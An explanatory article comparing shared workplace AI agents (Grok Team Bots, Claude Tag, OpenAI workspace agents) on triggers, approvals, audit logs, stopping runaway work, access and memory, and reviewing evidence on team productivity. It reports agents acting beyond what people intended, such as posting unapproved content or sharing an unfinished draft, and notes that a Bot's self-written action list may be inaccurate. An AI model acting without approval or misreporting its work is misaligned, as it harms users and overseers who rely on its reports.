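Someone who asks for an email expects it, but Grok Bot 1.0 is also supposed to find work by itself. xAI had this aim from the start. In August, SpaceXAI was already promising Bots that would follow up on neglected threads and pick up work before the user asked.

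Most work that starts without a message still begins with something a person set up. SpaceXAI's *Skills and routines*, updated on 19 November, lists the triggers for a routine:

- a schedule, with runs at least five minutes apart
- a Slack message, or an event in a software tool such as GitHub or PagerDuty
- an email to the Bot's own address, or a signal from another program

A person who sets up a routine agrees to a type of work without seeing each action. An overly broad trigger can therefore lead the Bot to take actions they never intended. One routine can run up to 200 times an hour, so a Bot told to respond to every message in a busy channel could post 200 replies before the limit stopped it. SpaceXAI advises users to name the channel and phrase that should start a routine, and to forbid the Bot from posting back without approval.

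Bots can also suggest work themselves. SpaceXSI's November launch post says that they can "offer to take it on", which implies that the user can decline. But the post also says that Bots can follow up on unfinished tasks, and a follow-up could be a message to a customer. Auto-review may then have no user request to compare the action with.

SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) shows one Bot that has drafted eight introductions, which will stay in the customer database until the user sends them. Another Bot reports that a launch post is already live, and the illustration doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

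When a routine or incoming message triggers an email from the Bot's own address, the Bot holds it as a draft. For other actions, Auto-review may show an approval card. The card expires after 30 minutes if it comes from background work, but has no time limit if it comes from a chat request. If a routine asks for approval at 2 a.m. and the rep doesn't see the card until morning, it will have expired and the Bot won't have acted.

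This failure is safe but annoying. The expired card may offer "Always allow next time", which would avoid the interruption but let the Bot take similar actions every night while nobody is awake. It would usually be better to run the routine during working hours, or have it prepare the work and leave the last step to the rep.

In October, each member's routines on a Team Bot ran only for that member. By 19 November, the routine menu could offer a choice between "Only me" and "Everyone with access". SpaceXAI doesn't explain who receives the approval card when a routine runs for everyone, so a team should test this with a harmless routine before sharing one that sends messages or changes records.

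### What the logs capture and omit

Enterprise customers have audit logs of how people set up and manage Grok Bot, and Action Recording, which logs what the Bots did.

| | Audit logs | Action Recording |
|---|---|---|
| Captures | Sign-ins and admin changes, new Bots, changes in access, app and Slack connections, routines | Use of tools and apps, commands, web pages visited, file transfers, messages sent, routine runs, and whether Auto-review, a hook or a member allowed or refused an action |
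| Omits | The actions Bots took | Message text, file paths, the details sent to each tool, screenshots, individual clicks and typed text |
| Default | SpaceXSI mentions no switch | Off |
| Plan | Enterprise | Enterprise |
| Where to find it | The Audit Log page, or the company's own security software | The company's own log system, if an admin sets up an export |

If Acme complained that it received the wrong price, audit logs might show who created the Bot and when its access changed. Action Recording could show that the Bot sent a message at 10:14 and whether the rep or Auto-review allowed it. Neither would contain the price, so an investigator would need the sent email, and perhaps the rep's help, because colleagues can't open the rep's private chat.

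Action Recording covers only what happens after an admin turns it on. Cursor keeps the recorded actions in an internal store for 90 days, but they don't appear on the Audit Log page. An admin who turns on recording without setting up the export may therefore have no records to look at after an incident.

Teams-plan customers get neither log. They can have the Bot end each important task with a list of what it did and what still awaits approval, as Cursor suggests. But the Bot writes that list, so if it misunderstood the task, the list may be wrong too. The sent folder, the customer database's change history and the Slack thread are better evidence, and someone should check that those systems keep their records long enough.

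### Stopping work in progress

Suppose a rep notices that the Bot has emailed the wrong renewal price to 30 customers and has 20 left to email. SpaceXSI tells users to send "Stop now" as a direct message, which takes priority over background work. This should prevent the remaining 20 emails, but it won't unsend the first 30, so the rep has to find those customers in the sent folder and email them a correction.

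The message may not stop everything the Bot has started. If the Bot handed some of the work to another Bot, the rep should open that Bot's chat and stop it too. The rep should also pause any routine separately, or it may start the same work again the next day. Hiding a Bot from the sidebar doesn't pause its routines.

If a Bot keeps going, an Enterprise admin can terminate the member's hosted computer. This stops the Bots running on it but doesn't delete the files or remove the member's access. The member's next session starts a fresh computer with the same disk. SpaceXSI describes this control only for members' computers, so it isn't clear whether an admin can also terminate the separate computer that a Team Bot uses in Slack channels.

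On either plan, the surest emergency step is to cancel the Bot's access in the outside service, for example by revoking its connection in the Google account or disabling its database key. The service will then reject the Bot's requests. For every Team Bot, someone should know where to do this, and that person may need admin rights in the outside service.

### Settings for a cautious start

Most of the choices below follow SpaceXSI's recommended setup for sensitive work, which also keeps shared logins off and lets only admins share Bots. The advice on drafts and recording is not part of that setup.

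| Setting | Cautious choice | Reason | Without the Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce Auto-review | On, with no exempt groups | Members can't turn review off, and it covers chats where nobody can approve | Ask members to leave Auto-review on; use read-only access in channels |
| Team Auto-review rules | "Ask first" for external email, payments, live systems and legal terms | These actions are hard to reverse | Have each member add the same personal rules |
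| Network access | An approved list, with "Apply to MCP servers" on | It limits where a misled Bot can send data | Block unneeded connectors, though Bots can still open those services' websites |
| Action Recording | On, with an export | It can't recover events from before it was on | Keep the outside services' own logs and ask the Bot for a list of actions |
| Drafts | Left on | A person sees the recipients and text before a message goes out | The same |
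| Execution on Local Computer | "Never allow" | Few Team Bots need access to a member's laptop | The same |

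## How rival shared agents handle the same choices

A Team Bot brings the apps, files and keys its owner gave it into the chats it joins. Anthropic's Claude Tag, which puts the AI model Claude into a company's Slack channels, instead gives Claude whatever access an admin has attached to the channel. Claude Tag came out on 23 June for customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). Anthropic still described it as a public beta on 4 December, so its rules may change as quickly as Grok Bot's.

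OpenAI's workspace agents are closer to Team Bots, because one person builds an agent and then shares it.

### Access that belongs to a channel

Everyone in a Slack channel shares one Claude. An admin can connect services for all of Slack, for one workspace or for a single channel, and everyone in a channel gets the same access. For example, Claude might be able to read the data warehouse from a general channel but change it only from the data team's private channel. Claude normally works through service accounts, so the warehouse's log shows Claude's account, not the person who asked.

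Suppose a marketer asks in a channel for a chart of last week's sign-ups. According to Anthropic's documentation of 1 December, the request goes through these steps:

1. Claude opens a thread and starts a sandbox, an isolated computer that serves only that thread.
2. Claude writes code in the sandbox and sends a request for the figures. The sandbox holds no passwords or keys.
3. A checkpoint called Agent Proxy compares the destination with the admin's rules. If no rule allows it, the request stops there. Otherwise Agent Proxy adds the service account's credential and passes the request on.
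4. The warehouse returns the figures, and Claude posts the chart in the thread, where the whole channel can see it.

The sandbox and any files left in it are gone a few minutes after Claude finishes. This can be a nuisance in long jobs, but it means a file from the leadership channel isn't still there when someone asks a question in a general channel, whereas it might be on a Team Bot's single computer.

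Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons for moving permissions from the person to the channel. The first is that Claude often works long after the person who asked has logged off. The second is that when three engineers and a product manager are directing the same task, it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* compares the arrangement to the bots many companies already use to release software, which also have their own accounts.

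The main consequence, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that someone who can't open a code repository can still ask Claude to read it if the channel has access. This is the confused deputy problem, although here an admin has accepted it in advance. Anthropic says admins can limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member should have. That works when one person's permissions are a subset of another's, as a junior analyst's might be of a director's. It doesn't help the ten sales reps in the earlier example, who have no customers in common.

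In June, Anthropic said it planned a further check, under which Claude would act only if both the channel and the person asking had permission. A rep in a channel that could reach all 5,000 records would then get only their own 500. But the reply would still appear in front of the other nine reps. To protect the records from every reader, Claude could use only

**C ∩ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ U₁₀**

where C is the set of records the channel can reach, U₁ to U₁₀ are the sets that each rep may see, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common. Here nothing would be left, and Claude couldn't answer any question about a customer. The narrow service account from the earlier example would be more useful. In any case, the planned check doesn't seem to have arrived: on 1 December Anthropic still said that Claude's abilities in a channel never depend on who asked.

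### Using a member's own accounts

A one-to-one direct message with Claude works much like a private chat with a Team Bot. Claude uses the member's own connected accounts, and the work counts against the member's plan. In a group message, Claude uses access that an admin has set up.

In June, Anthropic wrote that nobody could ever use a shared channel to get into someone else's private documents, since no personal credentials were involved. That promise now needs qualifying, because by 2 December Anthropic was letting Claude use a member's own connectors in a channel, though only for that member's requests and with their consent.

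In Anthropic's example, someone asks Claude in a channel to find a free half-hour on their calendar. Claude replies with a prompt that only they can see. They can refuse, or they can allow the work and review either every result before it goes into the thread or only those that look sensitive. If they choose to review everything, they see the proposed slot first and can keep the names of their other appointments out of the channel. They can also save their choice for future requests, but it then applies in every channel, including ones with a very different audience.

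When a member hasn't asked to review everything, Claude checks each result for passwords, health information, pay, customer deals, unannounced plans and similar material. Anthropic calls this "a screen, not a guarantee". The check doesn't cover whether others in the channel have the same access as the member. So Claude could share a seating plan from a restricted folder because nothing in it looks private, and it might hold back a customer's contract terms that everyone in the channel already knows.

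Colleagues can normally redirect a task by replying in its thread. But when Claude is using someone's personal connectors, it is supposed to treat colleagues' replies as information and take instructions only from the person who asked. A colleague's own request runs with the channel's access and can't use the other person's connectors, which is a firmer protection.

Enterprise admins can require members to review every result, but neither plan lets admins turn off personal connectors in channels. To keep a service out, an admin has to restrict its connector for the organisation. Enterprise admins could also turn off Claude Opus 5, the model that runs the checks. Claude would then decline these tasks, but members would lose the model for other work too.

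Claude never uses personal connectors for work it starts itself, such as running a routine or answering a message that doesn't mention it. A routine therefore can't search the email of the person who set it up, but it can use everything an admin has attached to the channel. In July, Anthropic's *Set up routines* said that anyone in a channel could edit or disable its routines. That makes it easy to fix a routine while its creator is away, but it also means that anyone in the channel could change what the routine does with the company's service accounts. On a Team Bot, colleagues can't edit or disable a member's own routine.

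### Notes that belong to a place

Claude Tag also organises its memory by place rather than by person. According to Anthropic's documentation of 25 October, Claude keeps notes for each channel and saves some facts without being asked. Anyone in the channel can read, add or correct a note, and an Owner, the most senior kind of admin, can edit or delete the files directly.

Claude also keeps workspace notes for conventions that apply across the company. It can add to them from any public channel and reads them in every channel, including private ones. What it learns in a private channel stays in that channel's notes, which protects the legal team's secrets from the rest of the company. But a mistake Claude picks up in a public channel can still reach the legal team through the workspace notes.

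Claude's memory rules have changed since the summer. In July, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that Claude automatically shared memory from public channels across the workspace. By October, a fact about one public channel could stay in that channel's own notes. Under the July rules, when a private channel became public, new sessions stopped reading the notes saved while it was private. Under the October rules, Claude continues to read those notes when the channel becomes public, so someone who joins afterward could ask for everything it remembers. The team should review the notes before opening the channel.

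Claude keeps separate notes for each member's direct messages. It stores them with the workspace, so disconnecting a member's Claude account doesn't delete them.

Claude keeps no separate memory for each person in a channel, so one person's preference can easily become everyone's. If a rep says, "Remember for this channel: send reports as tables," Claude will send colleagues tables too. But they can ask what Claude remembers and change it themselves, whereas on a Team Bot they would have to go through an owner or a Manager.

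Claude may still be able to read a Slack message after someone deletes it. Anthropic keeps a transcript of each session, including messages people later delete, and Claude can read old transcripts when someone asks it to look back.

### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI released workspace agents as a preview in April and later made them generally available to businesses and universities, according to its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). A builder gives an agent instructions, files, skills and apps, then shares it with individuals, groups or the whole workspace.

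OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* (copy from 22 November) describes three levels of access. The owner controls sharing and deletion, editors can change the agent and publish new versions, and everyone else can chat with it. Chat-only users can also read the agent's instructions and see its tools. Before giving a junior analyst's agent any figures, the finance director in the earlier example could therefore check whether it saves copies of reports in a shared folder. If an editor makes a bad change, the team can republish an earlier version.

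The builder of an OpenAI workspace agent chooses, for each app, whether people sign in with their own accounts or share one that belongs to the agent. In Slack, every app has to use a shared account because Slack can't pause a task while each person signs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). Claude Tag avoids this problem by using accounts that members have already connected and asking for consent in a private prompt.

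OpenAI recommends using a service account with narrow permissions for shared connections. A builder who uses a personal account instead creates the same risks as a shared login on a Team Bot. Admins can decide which roles may publish agents with shared connections. Once an agent is live in Slack, only its owner can change its apps.

OpenAI's agent asks for approval before it changes anything in an app, unless the builder turns this off. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain who gives that approval in Slack, so it's worth testing with a harmless change. Builders can also limit what an agent may ask an app to do, such as by allowing email only to the company's own addresses. These limits don't filter what the app returns, so an agent that can't search for the word "confidential" may still receive an email that contains it.

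As of 29 April, OpenAI kept an agent's memory separate for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, and didn't combine the two. This complicates its claim that agents improve as teams use them. If a rep corrects an agent in ChatGPT, the agent may remember the correction for that rep, but colleagues won't benefit until an editor adds it to the agent's instructions, files or skills. In Slack, others in the channel could benefit without an editor's help.

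OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT Spaces, another environment for people and agents to work together (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together*). A company choosing an OpenAI product now would need to check the rules for Spaces separately.

### What follows from tying access to a channel or a Bot

The Team Bot column below follows SpaceXSI's documentation from November.

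| | Claude Tag | ChatGPT workspace agent | Team Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people share | One Claude in each Slack channel | An agent that someone builds and shares | A Bot that someone builds and shares |
| Whose authority it uses in a channel | Service accounts chosen by an admin, or a member's own accounts for that member's task | A shared account for each app | Not specified, but probably whatever the owner or a Manager has added |
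| Who decides what it learns for everyone | Claude or anyone in the channel; an Owner can change it | Editors, through instructions, files and skills; not specified for a Slack channel's memory | The owner or a Manager, for lessons from teammates |
| What is on by default | Use by anyone in the connected Slack workspace; personal connectors, with consent; no access to outside systems until an Owner adds it | Approval before changes in apps; on Enterprise, the whole feature was off at launch | Sharing by any member; use of some Bots by Slack colleagues outside the team; shared logins are off |

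The difference between a channel and a Bot matters most when people move between channels. In the earlier example of a 20-person human resources department in a company with 500 people on Slack, an admin using Claude Tag could attach the pay data to the department's private channel. If one of the 20 then asked about salaries in a company-wide channel, Claude couldn't use that connection, so asking in the wrong place would do little harm. But anyone who joined the private channel would immediately get access to the pay data, so whoever can add people to that channel controls access to salaries, perhaps without realising it.

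If the department shared a Team Bot only with its 20 people, anyone else who joined the private channel could read the Bot's replies to others but couldn't ask it questions. The danger is that one of the 20 might ask about salaries in the company-wide channel, where the Bot would probably answer in front of everyone.

A workspace agent in Slack combines parts of both designs. Its owner chooses the channel, but the access comes with the agent. OpenAI says its role-based access controls apply in ChatGPT, and for Slack it advises builders to choose a trusted, employee-only channel. This suggests joining the channel may be enough to use the agent.

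The products also differ in how quickly a lesson spreads. In the earlier example, a rep says that Acme signs only annual contracts. Claude Tag can save this as a channel note that every colleague there can use immediately. If the rep is wrong, the error spreads just as fast, although anyone who spots it can correct it. A Team Bot's approval step may catch the error, but it delays the lesson, and someone has to keep up with the proposals. A workspace agent in ChatGPT keeps the lesson with one rep, so colleagues don't pick up a mistake but don't benefit from a correct lesson either. If ten reps need to know, an editor has to add the lesson or each rep has to learn it separately.

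A company trying more than one of these products can reuse the test with invented facts, but should choose where to ask for them based on the product. For Claude Tag, it could plant the facts in a private channel, then ask for them in a public channel and a direct message. For a workspace agent, it could plant them in one person's ChatGPT conversation, then ask for them in a colleague's conversation and a Slack channel.

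## Whether shared AI teammates help teams

Setting up a Team Bot, approving what it learns and testing it for leaks take time, and a team could avoid much of that work by giving each person a separate assistant. The best evidence on whether sharing is worth it comes from xAI's own staff, interviews at a large technology company and an experiment at a consumer goods company. None of it directly compares one shared agent with several personal ones.

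### What xAI's staff report

The boldest claim comes from Bennett, a salesperson in SpaceXAI's August launch post, who felt two to three times more efficient using a Bot without checking its work. Bennett showed the Bot a workflow once and now trusts it to run that workflow forever.

The quote shows that at least one salesperson found a job worth handing to the Bot and was happy with the result. It doesn't show how much time the Bot saved, because Bennett gave an impression rather than a measurement, and xAI chose which employees to quote. The quote also predates Team Bots by seven weeks, so it isn't evidence about whether sharing a Bot helps.

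The reason Bennett gives for the gain is also a problem. If a rep stops checking 20 reports a week and each check took five minutes, the rep saves 100 minutes. But if a colleague then spends two hours tracing and correcting one bad report, the team loses more time than the rep saved, and the rep might never hear about it.

Emma, the employee who stopped checking every 15 minutes, says the Bot has improved with time. It may have, but people also check less often as they get used to a tool, so they notice fewer mistakes.

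xAI has published less about the benefits of Team Bots. In September, SpaceXSI reported that they brief account teams each morning, coordinate engineering projects and answer data questions across the company. Those are uses, not results, and the sales team's later account has no figures either.

Independent reports from teams that use Team Bots were still hard to find in early December, two months after launch. Outside users have mostly written about personal Bots. On Cursor's forum, Steven_Hertz asked in *Grok Bots as always-on workers vs topic threads* how to keep topics separate when each Bot has one continuous conversation. Another user, Xariann, complained that this sends irrelevant material back to the model and raises the cost. In *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, Copes (2026) lists common failures, including Bots that keep talking and usage that runs out faster than expected. A shared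 Bot could have the same problems, but these users weren't testing one.

### A shared agent on more than 20 teams

The study that comes closest to examining a Team Bot in daily use is *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), by Qadri, Denton and colleagues at Google. They studied Team Agent, an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The teams included researchers, product staff and technical support, and the agent sent over 11,000 responses.

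Each team had its own copy of the agent, with its own memory and account. People could give that account access to files, as they would a colleague. The agent read the team's chat and could act without being asked. It filed bugs, scheduled meetings, summarised threads and created documents. It also coached people on how they spoke to each other, which xAI doesn't advertise as a use for Team Bots.

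In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the users were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers deliberately picked people with good and bad opinions of the agent, so we can't tell from the interviews which opinion was more common. Some of the paper's authors built the agent, but the people who ran the interviews hadn't, and the developers saw only the final findings and anonymous quotes.

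**Unwritten rules.** The agent often treated every file in a shared folder as current. In one case it compared versions of some documents, mistook the differences for errors and left many comments, which wasted part of a morning for several developers. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it couldn't tell an executive from the people who fix bugs.

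When someone asked a colleague how a poster was coming along, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft. The colleague had put the draft in the team folder, where the agent could open it, but didn't want anyone to see it yet. A Team Bot with correctly configured access could make the same mistake, because permission settings don't record whether a file is ready to share.

The agent's developers also kept one-to-one conversations out of the group chat, much as xAI promises to do with Team Bots. Some users found this made the agent less helpful. One contrasted it with a good program manager, who can hear something in private and act on it in a meeting without repeating it. Language models aren't yet reliable at that kind of discretion, so a team that wants privacy may have to accept a less useful agent.

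**Trust.** Several users compared the agent to an intern or a new hire who should start with easy work. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks in internal chats, where people could correct mistakes before they spread. But it was hard to judge what the agent was ready for, because it could debug code well and still get simple social rules wrong, a combination people rarely see in a colleague. One user told the agent to respond less often, and it agreed, but the user didn't know where it had recorded the instruction. Another user stopped trusting the agent early on and began to ignore it.

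**Control.** People who had chosen the agent tended to forgive its faults. A user who felt someone had imposed it on the team was much less patient. Several users felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. One said that when the agent replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed it was handling the matter and said nothing, even if its reply was useless. A team that measures only how many questions its Bot answers would count such a reply as a success.

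The agent also found things that a set of personal assistants might have missed. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that an engineer had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked. The lead approved it. In another case, the agent found a bug in a way that the user thought no person would have tried.

Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams choose such agents for themselves and gradually let them do more on their own as they prove reliable. This fits the interviews, but the researchers didn't test it against another approach. They had no comparison group and didn't measure time saved or errors made, so their study is weak evidence on whether a team would be better off without the agent, though it is good evidence of what can go wrong. Team Agent was also designed to be unusually proactive, so a Team Bot that mostly waits for questions should cause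 fewer of these interruptions.

### An experiment with 791 employees

Unlike the interviews, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), published in *Organization Science*, reports an experiment with random assignment and a measured outcome. Between May and July 2024, the researchers ran one-day online workshops at Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods such as nappies and razors. Employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, and the best proposals went to senior managers.

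The researchers analysed the work of 791 people randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was a chat tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and everyone who used it got an hour of training first. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or how.

The table gives the quality gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores varied among people who worked alone without AI.

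| Who did the work | Proposals | Average quality | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | Baseline | 5.8% |
| A pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

AI raised the average score of people working alone by roughly 10%, so they did about as well as pairs without AI. Pairs with AI scored only slightly higher than individuals with AI. They also scored higher than pairs without AI, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.242). If AI made no difference to pairs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth, but only their lead over people working alone without AI was clear.

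AI also had drawbacks that the average scores don't reflect. Each person or pair first came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% of the time for people with AI. Proposals from individuals with AI were also longer, at nearly 900 words instead of about 380. A busy manager might not have time to read proposals that long, although the judges did.

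The experiment tested AI help for individuals and pairs, not a persistent agent with shared memory. The chat tool didn't work in the company's apps or learn from one colleague to help another, and most of the pairs barely knew each other. The experiment also didn't compare pairs who shared one assistant with pairs in which each person had their own. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so these effect sizes are out of date. For a team considering a Team Bot, the most useful result is that ordinary individual assistance can be hard to improve on. A shared Bot has to be better than that as well as better than having no AI.

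### When individual gains cause trouble for everyone else

Ethan Mollick, a management scholar who also worked on the Procter & Gamble experiment, thinks individual assistance isn't enough. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) argues that a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI just has 10,000 private accounts. He says executives keep describing teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive. These teams finish projects that once took dozens of people, but they also take over work that belongs to legal, marketing or engineering, which causes political infighting and confusion about who should coordinate what.

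The mechanism is plausible. A rep who can produce ten contract proposals a day instead of two may feel five times as productive, but the legal team still has to read all ten. *AI Workslop* (Walther, 2026) uses the word "workslop" for AI output that makes one person more productive but creates a problem for someone else. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) contrasts the figure in its title with the 37% of companies that see a gain in profit. The gap fits Mollick's argument, but it could also arise because employees overestimate their gains or because profits take longer to appear.

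Mollick's evidence comes mainly from conversations with executives, who are more likely to mention dramatic cases than dull ones. "Ten to a hundred times" is therefore what they reported, not a measured average.

Anthropic's training lesson *why multiplayer ai matters* recommends that people and agents work in a shared space. It compares a personal assistant to a super suit that makes its wearer faster but can keep information from the rest of the team. Anthropic sells Claude Tag, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation.

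Mollick is less confident about that remedy. When his own team used Claude Tag, nobody knew whether Claude was an assistant, a peer or a coordinator. It took orders from everyone and produced a lot of material, with confusing results. He also says that agents tend to go back to whoever started a task rather than to the right person. Team Bots' approval cards in Slack have the same weakness.

The best reply to Mollick is that a company can share knowledge without sharing an agent. His own framework includes this option, which he calls "shared skills", where people work with their own assistants but draw on common procedures and expertise. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Learning to work together with AI*, largely agrees with Mollick but puts more weight on sharing knowledge this way. He suggests bringing the most productive AI users together with people who know the wider organisation, to find out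 which of those users' methods others could use. He also likes the idea of a team having its own AI, provided the team agrees on a specific role for it.

The Procter & Gamble experiment also supports the reply. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, that difference largely disappeared, even among people working alone. So a private assistant can sometimes help someone think beyond their own department. But it can't give them what a colleague learned from a customer yesterday, so the case for a shared Bot is stronger when people need that kind of information.

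fdaudens, in *ai is becoming multiplayer*, argues for a mixture: common knowledge and tools, private spaces for individuals, and shared spaces for teams. Team Bots already offer something like this. The practical question for a company is which jobs gain enough from a shared memory to justify maintaining it.

### A trial that a team could run

A company with 20 sales reps who do similar work could match them in pairs by experience and workload, then toss a coin for each pair to decide which rep joins a group that shares one Team Bot. The other ten reps would each have a personal Bot.

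Both groups should start with the same description, skills, source files and access to apps. If the personal Bots come from a template, someone may have to add the files by hand. Reps in both groups should connect their own accounts, because a shared login could make the Team Bot look better just because it can open more records.

The company would record two weeks of normal work, then run the trial for eight weeks. SpaceXSI claims that a Team Bot becomes more useful to everyone over time. If so, the shared group's advantage should be larger in the last four weeks than in the first four.

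| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Time | Minutes from starting a job to having a usable result, including rewritten requests, for a few common jobs such as renewal quotes |
| Errors found later | A reviewer who doesn't know which group did the work checks a random sample a month afterwards; the team also logs complaints and corrections |
| Repeated questions | Questions to colleagues that someone on the team had already answered during the trial |
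| Review effort | Minutes that reps, managers and other departments spend checking the work |
| Cost | Usage charges, plus the hours people spend maintaining the Bots and approving lessons |

Repeated questions matter because shared memory should help most with them. Once the owner has approved a fact that one rep taught the Bot, the other nine shouldn't need to ask. A question the Bot answers wrongly counts as an error, not a saving.

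The company should add up everyone's time, not only the reps'. In this invented result, each figure is the number of hours people spent per 100 finished jobs:

| | Shared Bot | Personal Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the job with the Bot | 50 | 60 |
| Checking the work | 15 | 10 |
| Correcting errors found later | 8 | 6 |
| Answering repeated questions | 3 | 8 |
| Maintaining the Bots and approving lessons | 12 | 5 |
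| **Total** | **88** | **89** |

The reps in the shared group would correctly say that they finished their work faster. They would save ten hours, but reviewers and the Bot's owner would spend most of that time on extra work, leaving the company with a net saving of one hour.

A trial this small can detect only large differences. A rough formula for the number of people needed in each group is

**n ≈ 2 × (2.8 / d)²**

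where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. The 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For an effect of 0.37, the gain for individuals in the Procter & Gamble experiment, *n* is about 115. With ten people in each group, the difference would have to be about 1.25. Comparing each rep with their own two weeks of earlier work would help, but probably not enough to find a modest effect.

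All ten reps in the shared group use the same Bot, so one badly written skill could slow them all down. The result would then reflect a flaw in that Bot, not in sharing itself. A company with many sales teams could get a more general answer by randomly assigning whole teams to one arrangement or the other. It could also add a third group with personal Bots and a common library of skills that everyone updates, to test whether sharing knowledge is enough without sharing a Bot.

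Before the trial starts, the company should write down how much time the Team Bot would have to save to be worth keeping, and what kind of error would end the trial early. Otherwise, someone who has spent weeks building a Bot can easily see a one-hour saving as a success.
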